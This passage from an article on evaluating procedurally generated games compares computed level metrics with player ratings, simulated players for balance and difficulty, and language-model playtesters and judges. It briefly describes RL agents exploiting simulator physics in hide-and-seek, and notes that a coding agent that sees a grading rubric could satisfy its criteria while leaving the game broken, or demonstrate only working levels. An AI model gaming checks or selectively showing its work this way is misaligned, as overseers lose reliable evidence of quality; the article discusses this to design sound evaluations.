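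*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025) defines quality more narrowly, as the share of a generator's output that meets stated conditions. If 20 of 100 Mario levels are playable, the score is 20%. It reports diversity and controllability separately. Controllability is how well the output matches a designer's request, such as a particular number of enemies. A program can check all three without a theory of what makes a level fun.

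Researchers are still inventing measures for kinds of games that older measures fit badly. *Metrics for Exploration Games*, drafted by Mawhorter and Mawhorter in August 2026, covers games in which players explore a connected map. It treats the map as a network of decision points and proposes the cyclic fraction, the share of those points that lie on a loop of three or more. A map with eight decision points on a loop and two in dead ends has a cyclic fraction of 80%, and the draft reports values around that for most full game maps. Loops matter because they can spare players from retracing their steps. For simplicity, the measure ignores what a player needs to pass between points, so a loop behind a door that stays locked until the final hour counts as much as an open one. The draft's comparison between games is unfinished. It includes no player ratings, and nobody has yet shown how the cyclic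 fraction relates to players' enjoyment.

### Mario levels and the people who played them

Mariño and colleagues were the first to systematically compare the common measures with players' opinions. They used four level generators for Infinite Mario Bros, a clone of Super Mario Bros. The Notch generator scatters enemies and obstacles according to a difficulty setting. Two others, HCTA+P and HCTA+R, join short pieces made by the Notch generator that people have rated for difficulty. HCTA+P orders the pieces so that difficulty rises to a peak and then falls, while HCTA+R varies difficulty at random. The fourth generator, ORE, produces levels with a clearly different structure.

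After a practice level, each of 37 people played one level from each generator, 148 levels in all. They rated how far they agreed that each level was enjoyable, good-looking and difficult, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), so a lower number means a more enjoyable, better-looking or harder level.

| Generator | Leniency | Linearity | Density | Compression distance | Enjoyment rating | Looks rating | Difficulty rating |
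|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCTA+P | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| HCTA+R | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.70 | 2.38 | 3.38 |
| ORE | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.27 |
| Notch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.62 | 2.92 | 3.84 |

Density is the average number of hills stacked at the same horizontal position. Compression distance estimates how much a generator's levels differ from one another by testing how well a compression program can use the similarities between two levels to shrink them.

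Levels from HCTA+P and HCTA+R scored practically the same on all four measures, but players enjoyed the HCTA+P levels more. The two generators differ mainly in how they order their pieces, which probably explains the result. Leniency adds up a level's dangers regardless of their order, and the other three measures do not capture how danger builds and eases. The difference in enjoyment was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with 37 players and a p-value below 0.05, so this comparison alone is modest evidence. But across the whole set of levels, every measure's correlation with enjoyment was also close to zero.

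Leniency was also a poor guide to difficulty. The two HCTA generators made much harsher levels than the other two by this measure, but players' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly between the four. Across all the levels, leniency and rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.199, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Linearity had a correlation of 0.18 with players' ratings of the levels' looks. Linearity and density did predict that ORE's levels would look different from the rest, but not that players would like their looks least. Mariño and colleagues concluded that such measures cannot replace a well-designed user study. They still recommended the measures for quick exploration and for qualities like structural variety, which a person could judge only after playing many levels from the same generator.

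### A better result from counting enemies

Two years later, Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017) reported much higher correlations in *Understanding Mario*. They used 2,715 existing ratings, which volunteers had given to 1,437 short levels over 125 play sessions. They tested four older measures, including linearity and leniency, and 85 new ones. Many of the new ones were very simple, such as the average position of the coins or the number of jumps needed to finish.

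Two volunteers had both rated 453 of the levels, and one of them had rated 38 levels twice. The team could therefore compare each measure's correlation with the ratings to the two volunteers' agreement with each other, and to one volunteer's agreement with their own earlier ratings.

| Quality | Best single measure | Correlation with ratings | Agreement between two people | Same person, rating twice |
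|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Looks | Presence and position of power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A simple count of enemies predicted difficulty better than leniency did, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.53. The count also predicted enjoyment almost as well as another person's rating would.

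Summerville and colleagues treated the agreement between two people as an upper limit on how well a measure could do, but the true limit is probably higher. Suppose each person's rating combines a judgement that players share with some personal noise. If two people's ratings correlate at $r$, a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate at $\sqrt{r}$ with either person's ratings, because only the ratings would contain noise. For enjoyment, this limit is $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67, well above the 0.42 that the enemy count achieved. The limits are 0.89 for difficulty and 0.62 for looks. These figures are rough because they come from only two volunteers, but they leave considerable room for better measures of enjoyment and looks.

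The team also combined the most useful measures in a statistical model that predicted each rating on the seven-point scale. It predicted the exact rating between 33% and 38% of the time, depending on the quality, and its average error was slightly more than one point. The model gave the lowest difficulty score to a level with two piranha plants, which rise out of pipes and sink back again. One player died there and rated it 6, probably because a plant had come up mid-jump. For another level, which had a dense cluster of enemies, the model predicted the maximum difficulty of 7, but one player rated it 2. An enemy there was about to walk off a ledge, which would leave a clear path for anyone who waited.

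### Why the two Mario studies disagree

The choice of levels probably explains much of the gap between 0.199 and 0.72. Mariño and colleagues wanted a fair comparison of enjoyment, so they adjusted their generators by hand until the levels seemed about equally difficult. That left little variation in difficulty for leniency to predict. The levels in the 2017 study all came from the Notch generator at many different difficulty settings. A higher setting tends to add enemies, so the number of enemies in a level is a good indicator of the setting that produced it. Summerville and colleagues acknowledged that the high correlation might only reflect how this generator makes levels hard.

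Narrowing the range of levels can greatly reduce a correlation. In the 2017 data, leniency correlated with difficulty at 0.53. If the relationship stayed the same but the levels varied only a third as much in leniency, the standard formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.20, almost exactly the 2015 result. The match may be a coincidence, because each study rescaled leniency to its own levels and the published scores do not show how much the original spreads differed.

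Length matters too. The 2015 levels were 160 tiles long and the 2017 ones only 20. A short level has little room for alternative routes or a gradual rise in tension, so the number of enemies explains more of the players' ratings. Enemy count was also a better measure than leniency on the same levels, which accounts for the part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.72.

A correlation of 0.72 is therefore good evidence about short levels from one generator, but weak evidence about anything else. For example, a coding agent that rewrites its generator could start making levels hard with awkward jumps instead of enemies. The old correlation would then no longer apply, and someone would have to collect new ratings to check whether the measure still predicts them.

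Using a measure as a target causes a related problem. Summerville and colleagues hoped that programs that search for good levels would use their measures. In their data, players tended to enjoy levels with more enemies, but no level had more than 15. A search program that scored levels by their number of enemies would soon produce levels with far more than that, which nobody had rated and few people would enjoy.

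### Minecraft villages

A program can check whether a player can reach the end of a Mario level, but a Minecraft village has no end to reach. Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, studied ten generators from an annual competition. Each year, 8 to 11 judges had walked through the generated villages and scored each generator for functionality, narrative, looks and adaptation to the terrain. The researchers ran the same generators at 20 places on a new map and computed 14 measures for each village, some borrowed from platform games.

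Of about 70 correlations tested between the measures and the judges' scores, five had p-values below 0.01. The strongest was 0.85, between the functionality score and the share of added blocks that a player can use, such as beds and chests. The number of different block types correlated at 0.81 with the narrative score. Linearity and density correlated only weakly with the overall score, and no measure correlated with the scores for looks or adaptation to the terrain at p < 0.01.

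If none of the measures were related to the scores, 70 tests would produce about 0.7 results with a p-value below 0.01 on average. The study found five, which is clearly more, but the tests overlap. Four of the five results involve usable blocks or food, two measures that have a correlation of 0.78. A strict correction for 70 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0007, and the lowest in the study was 0.002. Hervé and Salge called the result relatively weak. Generating more villages would not have helped much, because the judges scored whole generators and there were only ten.

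Map size creates another difficulty. The study calculated entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict a block from its neighbour, over the whole map, so the result mostly described hills and soil that the generator had never touched. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge, 2025) argues that measures should focus on the parts that players notice. It defines a landmark as a feature that stands out, a monument as a landmark that also evokes a memory or feeling, and a beacon as a monument that makes the player want to act. A dark tower on the horizon could be all three. The concepts are meant for building measures, and the researchers have not yet tested them against ratings.

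*Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) had earlier tried to measure what players see by calculating the area visible from points in each village. The perimeter of that area correlated with the judges' scores for adaptation to the terrain, which none of the 2021 measures had captured convincingly.

### Measures for whole games

Cameron Browne and Frederic Maire scored whole board games in *Evolutionary Game Design* (2010). Their program, Ludi, played each set of rules against itself and computed dozens of measures from these games, such as how often the lead changed and how far behind the eventual winner had been. They compared the measures with people's preferences among existing games, then used the measures to select new rule sets that the program had evolved. A publisher later released one of these games, Yavalath. This is good evidence that Ludi could find at least one appealing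 game, but it does not show how reliably the scores separate good games from bad ones.

*Mortar* (2026) applies a similar idea to small video games. Its main measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. Here it reflects how well a game rewards skill. Ten people rated six of the generated games for interest, novelty, fun, frustration and ease of understanding. The games' total scores generally rose with $\tau$, but one comparison went the opposite way. With only six games, this agreement could easily be due to chance.

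### What researchers do in practice

Computed measures remain the most common form of evidence, even though few studies have validated them. Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems*, surveyed papers published between about 2018 and 2023 and found 86 that introduced a new level generator. Of these, 37 calculated features directly from the level data, 27 used human players, and 11 compared the new generator with one from earlier research. These groups could overlap. The survey counted any use of a method, however small or flawed, so some of the 27 papers with human players may have had very few.

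The shortage of comparisons makes it hard to tell whether generators are improving. More than half of the papers (47) tested their generator in a game or level format the researchers had created themselves, so anyone comparing it with another generator would first have to adapt the other one. Withington and colleagues suspect that some researchers include numbers mainly because readers expect a results section. They suggest that some papers would be clearer if they described the generator and showed sample levels without scores.

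Two recent papers largely agree with Mariño and colleagues about which qualities can be computed and which need human judgement. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats validity and diversity as properties of the generated content, but calls for human evaluation for claims about players' enjoyment, understanding or sense of pacing. *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (2026), which uses a language model to write generators, recommends human review for pacing and visual style because scores for solvability, quality and diversity do not fully capture them.

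Measures with no proven link to enjoyment can still help a supervisor notice that something has changed. If a coding agent rewrites its level generator overnight, a new density map can show that most levels are now near-copies of each other, or that the gentle ones have disappeared. The supervisor can then have people play levels from the affected parts of the map instead of a random sample.

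## Simulated players as tests of balance, difficulty and exploits

A density map can show that a level generator has changed, but finding out whether the levels work requires playing them. A simulated player is a program that does this in a person's place. Some simulated players use search, trying out possible continuations in a copy of the game before each move and picking the move with the best results. Others use reinforcement learning, playing many times and gradually favouring the actions that earn rewards. Such programs can play thousands of games overnight, so sampling error is rarely the main worry. It is harder to determine how closely their play has to resemble people's, which depends on whether the test is for balance, difficulty or exploits.

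### Forbidding a strategy to find out what it is worth

Having programs play a game and counting how often they use each option is an obvious way to study its balance, but an option can be important even if it is rarely used. For much of a chess game, players move their knights far more often than their kings, but being able to move the king is still important.

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed measuring how much an option matters by forbidding it to one player. The restricted player faces an unrestricted opponent who knows about the ban, and the tester records the restricted player's win rate, counting a tie as half a win. If the game is otherwise even, the win rate stays at 50% when the option is worthless and falls further the more the option matters.

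Rock-paper-scissors can be played with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. This makes rock pointless, because the well gets the same result or a better one against every option. Two perfect players would each choose paper, scissors and the well a third of the time. The win rates below assume that both sides play as well as they can under the ban.

| Forbidden option | How often perfect players use it | Restricted player's win rate |
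|---|---|---|
| Rock | Never | 50% |
| Well | One third of the time | 44.4% |
| Paper | One third of the time | 33.3% |
| Scissors | One third of the time | 33.3% |

Counting moves would rate the well as highly as paper. Restricted play shows that losing the well hurts a player much less than losing paper, because rock is a tolerable substitute.

A simulated player can also be restricted in how it chooses moves, for example by moving at random or looking only one move ahead. If such a player still wins often against a strong opponent, planning gives little advantage in the game.

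Jaffe and colleagues built a tool that computes these win rates and applied it to Monsters Divided, a card game for teaching fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has a red, a green and a blue monster, plus power cards that add to a fraction or multiply it. The game is small enough for a program to work out perfect play. Jaffe's thesis, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, gives the results for successive versions. When the power card added 1/2, a player who never used green won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.4% without blue and 7.8% without red, so green was the monster players could most easily do without. When the card added 2 instead, all three figures were about 10.8%. Another card multiplied a fraction by 2/3. Players who never used it on their own monster still won 47.4% of games, so using it that way was nearly worthless.

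After about twenty versions, the designers had one they thought was worth playtesting. Their account of the session ends there, so it has no results from children to compare with the tool's. The thesis also acknowledges that a ban may affect a perfect player much more or less than a real one. But the designers were using the figures to discard bad versions before any child saw them, and rough figures are good enough for that.

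### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

Perfect players are less useful for studying chess. No program can compute perfect play, and if one could, every game would end with the same result, most likely a draw. To see how a rule change affects each side's chances, a tester needs strong players who make mistakes.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) studied ordinary chess and nine variants using AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained a separate copy from scratch for each version of chess. Each copy then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To keep the games from repeating, each copy chose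 the first ten moves for each side partly at random, favouring those it rated highly.

The table gives White's average score for some of the variants, with a win as 100% and a draw as 50%.

| Rules | One second per move | One minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo: pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
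| Pawns can also move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |

With 10,000 games, the margin of error is at most one percentage point, so Torpedo clearly gives White a larger advantage than ordinary chess does. The four variants with the fewest draws also gave White the largest advantages, a trade-off for the many people who want to change the rules of chess to reduce draws. Variants with fewer draws also tended to have fewer plausible openings. The researchers estimate that ordinary chess has the equivalent of 2.6 trillion plausible ways to play the first ten moves on each side. Torpedo has about half as many, while a slower variant in which pawns move only one square at a time has about 30,000 times as many.

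White's advantage shrank in every chess variant tested when AlphaZero had more time per move. A measure of balance therefore applies to a set of rules only at a particular strength of play. For example, allowing pawns to move sideways gave White a larger advantage than ordinary rules did at one second per move, but a slightly smaller one at one minute. That reversal could be chance, because AlphaZero played only 1,000 games per variant at the slower speed.

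Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that these differences carry over to people, but leave the testing to others. They cite one human tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, in which 89% of games had a winner. This is consistent with AlphaZero's games, which had fewer draws without castling, but a single tournament cannot show how many of those games would have been draws under ordinary rules. AlphaZero's main advantage is speed. The researchers estimate that it can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play within a day, whereas judging a new variant the traditional way would require a large community of players.

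### Predicting which levels people will fail

Difficulty depends on the player even more than balance does, but an agent that plays much worse than people can still be useful if it struggles on the same levels as they do.

King, which makes the puzzle game Candy Crush Saga, built an agent that imitates human players. In Candy Crush, players swap neighbouring sweets to form matching lines. *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2020) describes how Gudmundsson and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on records of people's moves and used it to predict the move a person would most likely make on new levels. According to slides by King's Asadi (2019), the network gives a probability to each of 144 possible moves, the agent plays every level, and the company compares the agent's success rates with those of past players. The agent's results on a new level then indicate how hard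 people will find it.

King had excellent data for checking the agent, but the published evidence is thin. *Playtesting Candycrush*, a blog post about the 2018 paper, calls the paper a bit vague on the actual numbers, though it does show a positive correlation between the agent's success rates and people's. King evidently finds the approach useful. In GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*, the company says its playtesting bot reduces the time designers spend adjusting levels, and that the key requirement is that the bot play like a human.

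In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020), Roohi, Relas and colleagues at Aalto University and the game company Rovio studied Angry Birds Dream Blast, a mobile game in which players pop groups of matching bubbles with a limited number of moves. They had data from 95,266 people on 168 levels and wanted to predict each level's pass rate and churn. A player's pass rate is one divided by the number of attempts they needed, so somebody who succeeds on the second try scores 0.5, and the level's pass rate is the average over its players. Churn is the share of players who try the level and then stop playing the game for at least seven days.

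The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on each level, without any records of human play. They recorded 16 statistics for each agent, such as how often it passed and how many moves it had left. They then fitted a linear regression to the human data for four fifths of the levels and used it to turn the agents' statistics into predictions for the remaining fifth. The predicted pass rates were off by 0.11 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a level that people usually pass on the second try, but it could make a level with a pass rate of 0.2, where people need about five attempts, look as if it takes three.

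Churn was harder to explain because the mix of players changes as the game goes on. A difficult early level drives away people who give up easily, so those who reach later levels are more persistent, and an equally difficult level drives away fewer of them. Roohi and colleagues therefore added a simulated population of 2,000 players, each with a level of skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. At each level, a simulated player passes if their skill exceeds the level's difficulty. Otherwise they improve slightly and try again, until they pass or give up. Some who pass leave out of boredom. The remaining players move to the next level, and the model copies some of them at random to keep the population at 2,000.

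This reduced the average error in predicted churn from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points. The remaining error still matters because churn varies much less between levels than pass rates do. When the simulated population used real pass rates instead of the agent's predictions, the squared error for churn fell by another 71%. The game-playing agent therefore caused more of the error than the player model did, even though the player model was very simple.

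The agent could hardly pass the hardest levels, so Roohi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players*, added search to make it stronger. On the five hardest levels, the original agent had passed at most 0.6% of the time, while the new one passed between 15% and 60%. Better play alone did not improve the predictions. With the same 16 statistics as before, the squared error for pass rates rose slightly, from 0.0195 to 0.0205. It fell to 0.0142 only when the team also kept just a few statistics that closely track human results, and took some of these from the agent's best attempts alone. People get better at a level as they retry it, which may be why an agent's best attempts predict human results better than its average ones.

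Even the weaker agent's pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's, so a designer could use it to pick out levels that are probably much too hard. Neither study tested whether designers make better decisions with these predictions. Training also took about 60 hours per level on a 16-core machine, or roughly 10,000 hours for the whole game. A coding agent that can write a game in 17 minutes would produce games far faster than this kind of agent could be trained to test them.

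### Physics tricks in hide-and-seek

Exploits are the easiest findings to verify. If an agent walks through a wall, the recording proves that the game allows it, even if the agent plays nothing like a person.

The best-known examples came from an experiment that was not meant to find exploits. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in.

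Later, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation let them do this while holding the box they stood on. The researchers had expected chasing and fort-building, but according to Quanta Magazine they "never saw it coming". Packt Hub lists other tricks. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it for ever, because nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

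These agents played 100 million rounds before the seekers used ramps well, and box surfing took longer still. If 100,000 people each played ten rounds a day, they would take 100 days to play 100 million rounds. People would surely need far fewer, because they already know what a ramp is for, while the agents had to discover everything by trial and error.

When agents are used to test balance, the result can depend on when training stops. A tester who stopped after 50 million rounds would have seen hiders in shelters that the seekers did not yet know how to enter, and could have concluded that the game favours hiders. By 100 million rounds, that conclusion would no longer have held. Unlike a fixed set of strategies, agents that train against each other can invent a new strategy that upsets an equilibrium, but a period without new strategies does not show whether another one is coming.

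The rewards also limit what such agents find. The hide-and-seek agents' rewards did not encourage them to search for flaws that didn't help them hide or seek. An agent rewarded for winning a card game might never discover that a certain sequence of clicks duplicates gold, though human players would find it quickly.

### Shortcuts that agents miss

Speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a game as fast as possible, is a good test of exploit finding because many records depend on glitches and routes that the designers never intended. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on language models on speedruns of nine games. In most of the tests, the agent wrote a full list of button presses in advance instead of playing in real time. It then learned how far those presses got in the game, edited the list and tried again, usually 200 times.

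The study reports no agent discovering a new shortcut. In Mario Kart 64, the human record for the chosen track uses a shortcut that skips most of the course, but every model drove the ordinary route. The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a nearly perfect run of Super Mario Bros. lasting about five minutes, which it shortened by three frames, about a twentieth of a second. Combining two such runs saved 26 frames. By contrast, human players found a major glitch in the same game 40 years after its release.

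The starting point strongly affected how well the agents explored. In the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, seven agents started with a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames, and none improved on it by more than 12%. When the agents had to find their own route, five of the six tested both ways finished about four to five times faster than with the slow run as a guide. Having a working solution apparently led them to make small edits. A route that skips most of a racetrack is hard to reach through small edits, because many of the intermediate attempts would fail to finish.

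More feedback helped the agents improve on a slow start. When the researchers let them test up to 200 candidate runs before each submission, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result from the same slow start fell from 9,428 frames to 1,847, within 7% of the human record. On a level of Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after testing about 220,000 runs over 114 hours. A studio that uses agents to look for exploits should therefore give them many attempts and should not start them all from a recording of normal play.

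These results come from mid-2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of the model that Willison and Salge used to make their games, and newer models may do better. The agents were also trying to minimise time on levels that people had studied for years, with a precise score after every attempt. Finding an unknown exploit in a newly generated game is a different task, and in some ways an easier one, because nobody has yet removed the obvious faults.

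People may also be unable to use an exploit that a program finds. Someone who edits inputs frame by frame can produce timing that no player could match by hand. Testers could replay each exploit with small random timing errors and first fix the ones that still work, since players are most likely to reproduce those.

### One strong player and a varied public

The main objection to all these methods is that a program trained to win represents only one kind of player, while a game's actual players include beginners, experts, collectors, show-offs and people passing the time. In a thesis, Jaffe makes a similar criticism of earlier work on balance. Jaffe argues that many games owe most of their depth to differences between their players, so anyone analysing a game should take account of how those players behave.

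AlphaZero's games show how a strong player's habits can distort the results. When stalemate counted as a win, 37.2% of its decisive games ended that way, partly because checkmate scored no higher. In a variant that lets players capture their own pieces, it occasionally captured its own queen in a winning position, since a faster win scored no higher either. It also found what looks like a refutation of the Chigorin Defence, an opening, in a variant where pawns can move sideways. White won every game in a small sample of slow games, but did so by building a long-term advantage that is not obvious to humans, so club players might use the opening happily for years.

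Mahlmann, Togelius and Yannakakis compared three ways of scoring the rules of strategy games through simulated play and found that the scores depended on which artificial agent was playing.

The differences between simulated and human players matter more for some uses than others. They hardly matter for an exploit that people can reproduce, because one determined player can find it and tell others. For difficulty, they make the results nearly useless unless somebody calibrates the agent against people, as King and Rovio did. Balance falls in between. A dominant strategy that strong agents find will probably reach the public eventually, but the agents' win rates may be a poor guide to what beginners experience in the first month.

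One approach is to make simulated players imitate people, as King's agent does. In a thesis on Candy Crush, Anghileri (2018) compared simulating several strategies with simulating only one, learned from a random selection of people's games. Using several strategies reduced the average error in predicted success rates on new levels by 13%, and the squared error by about 23%. This is direct evidence from real players that variety improves predictions, though the gain is modest.

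Agents that imitate human players need a great deal of data, and they fail where there is none. Roohi and colleagues point out that if a puzzle introduces a new mechanic, the agent has no human moves to copy, and its behaviour is undefined. Designers are likely to want a test most when a mechanic is new.

Other researchers give a trained agent human weaknesses instead. Guzdial, Sturtevant and Li did this with 1,437 levels of Infinite Mario, evidently the collection that Summerville and colleagues used to study enemy counts. Their agent's button presses do not always have the intended effect, but it can accept a penalty to reduce the error, much as a person can concentrate harder on a difficult jump. An agent with perfect reflexes would rate a jump that needs exact timing as no harder than any other.

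Roohi and colleagues' simulated population adds variety with less computation, because it needs no extra training. One pass through all 168 levels takes less than a second. When the researchers removed persistence from the model, the squared error for churn rose from 0.00008 to 0.00010. When they removed the random variation in a player's skill and patience from level to level, a crude allowance for good and bad days, the error rose to 0.00014, about as bad as the plain regression.

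Persona agents differ in motive as well as skill. In a dungeon game, one agent might earn points for collecting treasure, another for killing monsters and a third for reaching the exit quickly. Holmgård and colleagues (2018) built such search agents to compare dungeon maps. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2017) had agents with different playing styles compete at a board game, and the matches exposed defects in its rules. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes how Pfau and colleagues went further for Aion, a large online role-playing game, and built models to represent a specific population of players.

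A set of personas can show that a map is dull for treasure hunters or impossible for cautious players. The evidence that personas predict how the public will play is weaker, because the designer chooses their motives and usually has to guess how common each one is. The overall result depends on these proportions. Roohi and colleagues could estimate the make-up of their player population because they had live data from the same game, and they advise refitting the model when new levels come out. A game that a coding agent has just finished has no such data. The agent's supervisor can run a wide range of personas and look for any that breaks the game, but won't know how many players resemble each one until people start to play.

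## Language-model agents as playtesters and judges of generated games

The agents that learned Angry Birds needed about 60 hours of training for each level and could play nothing else. An agent built on a general-purpose language model needs no such training and can start playing a newly generated game when given a browser and a page of instructions. It can also describe a game's faults in words, rather than only producing a win rate. Researchers now use these agents to test and score generated games, and in 2026 several groups compared the results with people's judgements.

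### Playing through the screen

In Play2Code, Huang and colleagues' game-building system, an AI playtester receives a screenshot of the game and a short guide to the rules and controls, written by the coding agent. It sends a click, a drag or a key press to the browser, then looks at the next screenshot. It cannot read the game's code, internal variables or error messages, so it has to judge the game from what a person at the same screen would see. At the end, it writes a report that lists the faults by severity and suggests fixes. The software logs every action and observation, so if the agent reports that enemies stand still when they should patrol, a developer can go back to the frames where that happened.

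Some of the agent's instructions are meant to prevent hasty verdicts. It waits briefly to tell a loading screen from a frozen game, and in a platform game it must make at least two different attempts before reporting that a level is blocked.

The agent also has to play well enough to reach the parts that need testing. Huang and colleagues tested three models on 118 levels from 20 simple browser games. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 82% of the levels within 20 attempts, compared with 92% for people. The gap was wider in platform games, where GPT-5.4 passed 64% within ten attempts and people passed 87%. These games require exact timing and keep running while the model computes its next move.

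### Checking a judge against people

A model judge can play in the same way but score the game against a rubric, a written list of behaviours the game should show. PlaytestArena, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, contains 200 descriptions of browser games and 1,548 criteria, about eight per game. Five experts wrote them. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour a tester could see on screen, so "the spawn rate increases each wave" was acceptable but "the difficulty curve feels right" was not. The judge, GPT-5.5, plays each generated game and marks every criterion as pass or fail.

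Three people then marked the same criteria for all 200 games, without knowing which system had made a game or what the judge had decided. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of criteria, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%. Some agreement is bound to occur by chance, because most criteria pass or fail clearly and two careless markers who usually ticked "pass" would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

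$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 between the judge and people and 0.68 between people, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement in the first case and 73% in the second. In plain counts, the judge and a person disagreed about roughly one criterion per game, and two people disagreed about two criteria in every three games. That is good enough to replace a person for most checks of this kind.

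Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 all ranked the study's three game-building methods in the same order, but the scores varied more. The same set of Play2Code games passed 70.8% of the criteria when Opus judged them and 75.4% when Gemini did. A supervisor can therefore use any of these judges to compare two generators, but a fixed pass mark for publication would have to be set for one judge and recalibrated whenever the judge changes.

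A game can also fail a criterion because the agent judging it made a mistake. Huang and colleagues inspected the records of 50 play sessions and found that the agent had understood the game and played it sensibly in 46. In one of the clear failures, it overlooked a small, faint button that a person could see and concluded that the game would not start. In other cases, it was impossible to tell whether the game or the agent was at fault. When an agent keeps missing a jump, the game may allow too little time or the agent may be too slow. A supervisor should have a person check reports that a game is impossible before a coding agent starts making it easier.

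### Why the tester does not keep the score

Play2Code's playtester never sees the rubric. If it did, its suggested fixes would reveal the criteria to the coding agent, which could then satisfy eight listed behaviours and leave the rest of the game broken. The pass rate would rise but be a poor measure of the game's quality.

The playtester's own opinion would be a poor substitute for a separate score. Play2Code allows five rounds of building and testing, but stops early if the playtester reports with high confidence that it has completed the game or reached an ending. It stopped early in 93.5% of tasks, yet the finished games failed between 28% and 43% of their criteria on average, depending on which model built and tested them. A game can evidently reach an ending even when much of what its description called for is missing or broken.

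Play2Code had a pass rate of 66.8%, against 52.2% for OpenGame, which never plays its games. Separate tests with GPT-5.4 show how much playtesting contributed. The full system reached 72.3%. It reached 64.1% without its memory of earlier rounds and tasks, and 58.7% with the memory but no playtester, when the coding agent had to check its work by rereading the code. Feedback from play therefore raised the pass rate more than memory did. Playtesting also added to the cost, which was about $17 per game for Play2Code and about $12 for OpenGame.

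People were still better playtesters than the language-model agent. Five computer science students replaced it for 50 games on which the system had made moderate progress, and their reports led to higher scores in every round. The difference grew in the later rounds because the students kept finding subtle faults after the obvious ones were gone.

Models also differ in the feedback they produce. GPT-5.4 wrote mostly about broken functions and unresponsive controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments concerned the games' appearance. A coding agent that revises its game using feedback from a single model will tend to focus on the aspects that model comments on most, so using two different models as testers is an easy precaution.

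The judge is not fully independent of the player, even though their roles are separate. Both are language models that work from screenshots, so they may miss the same things. The human annotators used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge would catch faults that the rubric's writers did not think of.

### Choosing what the judge sees

Earlier benchmarks had models grade games that nobody had played. *V-GameGym* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to grade each game's code and another to grade screenshots and a short video. GPT-5's games averaged 96.6 out of 100 for code but only 17.6 for screenshots and 20.7 for video. The screenshots and video revealed problems that the code scores did not reflect, but a video made without a player cannot show whether the controls work.

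*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, requires coding agents to demonstrate the games they build. Its 140 tasks use Godot, an open-source game engine. With each finished game, the agent must submit recordings of timed mouse and keyboard input. The evaluation software starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the input, captures video of the result and passes two frames per second to a model judge with a hidden rubric. Each demonstration is therefore suited to the game's own controls, and the judge does not have to work out how to play.

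Because the agent under test chooses the demonstration, it can show a level that works and leave out one that crashes. The rule also penalises agents that fail to supply a usable recording, whatever the quality of their games. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.15%, partly because it often failed to supply one. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in June, at 41.46%, and Mao and colleagues' method has since reached 60.05% on the same benchmark.

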